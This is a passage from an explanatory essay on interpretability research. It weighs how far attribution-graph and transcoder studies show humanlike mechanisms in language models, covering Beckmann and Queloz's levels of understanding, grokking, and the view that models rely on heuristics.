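Ameisen and colleagues tested their method on randomly sampled text, using a small 18-layer model. They replaced all its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, without error nodes to correct the transcoder's errors, and compared its most likely next token with the original model's. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude very easy ones. The two models' top predictions matched 50% of the time.

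This test is demanding because an error in one layer can distort every layer after it. It also shows how much the transcoder misses on ordinary text. The result doesn't show how many of the prompts involved a humanlike mechanism, or how many a person could have understood from a graph.

The researchers also made the same changes to activity in the original model and in the version the graph describes. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. In the case studies, they usually changed a whole group of features at once and used the range of layers with the strongest effect. These experiments are good evidence for the broad outline of a circuit, but not for every connection in it.

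*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) uses a tool that writes explanations of interpretability results, and adds a comparison with random features. Removing the features and paths that a cross-layer transcoder identified changed the model's output much more than removing random ones. The tool's explanations of circuit graphs got perfect scores for matching the graphs, but those scores don't show whether the graphs matched the model. The prompts were also chosen as examples, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on typical text.

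Better controls can't solve the whole problem, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this partly to redundancy, since a network often has more than one route that could produce a behaviour on its own. Many rival circuits can remain even when researchers keep only those that are both accurate and simple.

One researcher could explain a model's answer "Austin" by a route through Texas, and another by a direct link from Dallas. Both explanations would do better than a random network. If researchers prefer the explanation that makes more sense to them, they will tend to choose the more humanlike one. The experiment that replaced Texas with California was valuable because the two explanations predicted different answers. A claim that a mechanism is humanlike is most convincing when researchers have tested it against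 a specific rival explanation.

Studies with more prompts and models help show which findings are typical. The rhyme replications, for example, found little planning like Haiku's in open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for computing attribution graphs on popular open models, so outside researchers can now run more of these studies.

To find out how common humanlike mechanisms are, researchers would have to draw prompts at random from ordinary use and decide in advance what counts as humanlike. Several people would have to label each graph separately, without knowing which result the others expected. The researchers would also have to report every prompt they couldn't explain, since the hypothetical example shows how much the estimate depends on those prompts. None of the studies described here has done all of this.

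### How humanlike the mechanisms are overall

Lindsey and colleagues found planning, multi-step reasoning and concepts shared between languages, but they also found that the model uses several routes at once on almost every prompt. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route leads from Jordan to basketball, and another leads from the word "sport" to sports in general. The researchers say their most consistent finding is how complex the computation is, even for simple prompts.

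The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that some of these mechanisms amount to kinds of understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes.
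- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that explains them.

Their main example of the first is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This is good evidence that Claude uses this abstract concept, but the researchers had found millions of features, and this one was unusually clear. Beckmann and Queloz mention many other features, but examples can't show what proportion of all features are as clear as this one.

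Beckmann and Queloz cite *grokking* as evidence that models can find general principles. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples for a long time, then quite suddenly becomes able to solve new ones. Its internal workings usually become simpler then too. The best-known cases are small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic. Grokking therefore shows that such training can produce a general method, but not that large language models usually have one.

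Beckmann and Queloz accept that models also rely on memorised text and shallow rules, so they think it makes more sense to ask which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task than whether language models in general understand. In their view, models differ from people in using many mechanisms in parallel. This is probably true of addition, where people seem to work in steps. It is less clear elsewhere, since people make quick associations, such as from "lion" to "stripes", alongside deliberate reasoning.

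Other researchers, such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, think language models rely mostly on heuristics. The strongest support for this view comes from studies of arithmetic and Othello, where researchers matched many neurons to narrow rules and found no general procedure. It is therefore risky to infer a humanlike method from a model's correct answers, or even from an accurate internal representation of the board.

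But "mostly" is also a claim about frequency, and the evidence for it is biased toward narrow rules, which are among the easiest mechanisms to find. Researchers can list the possible rules and check each neuron against them. A general procedure spread over many neurons and attention heads would be much harder to recognise. Even in the Othello layer that simple rules explained best, more than half the neurons didn't fit them well, and some of those could belong to a procedure that nobody has identified.
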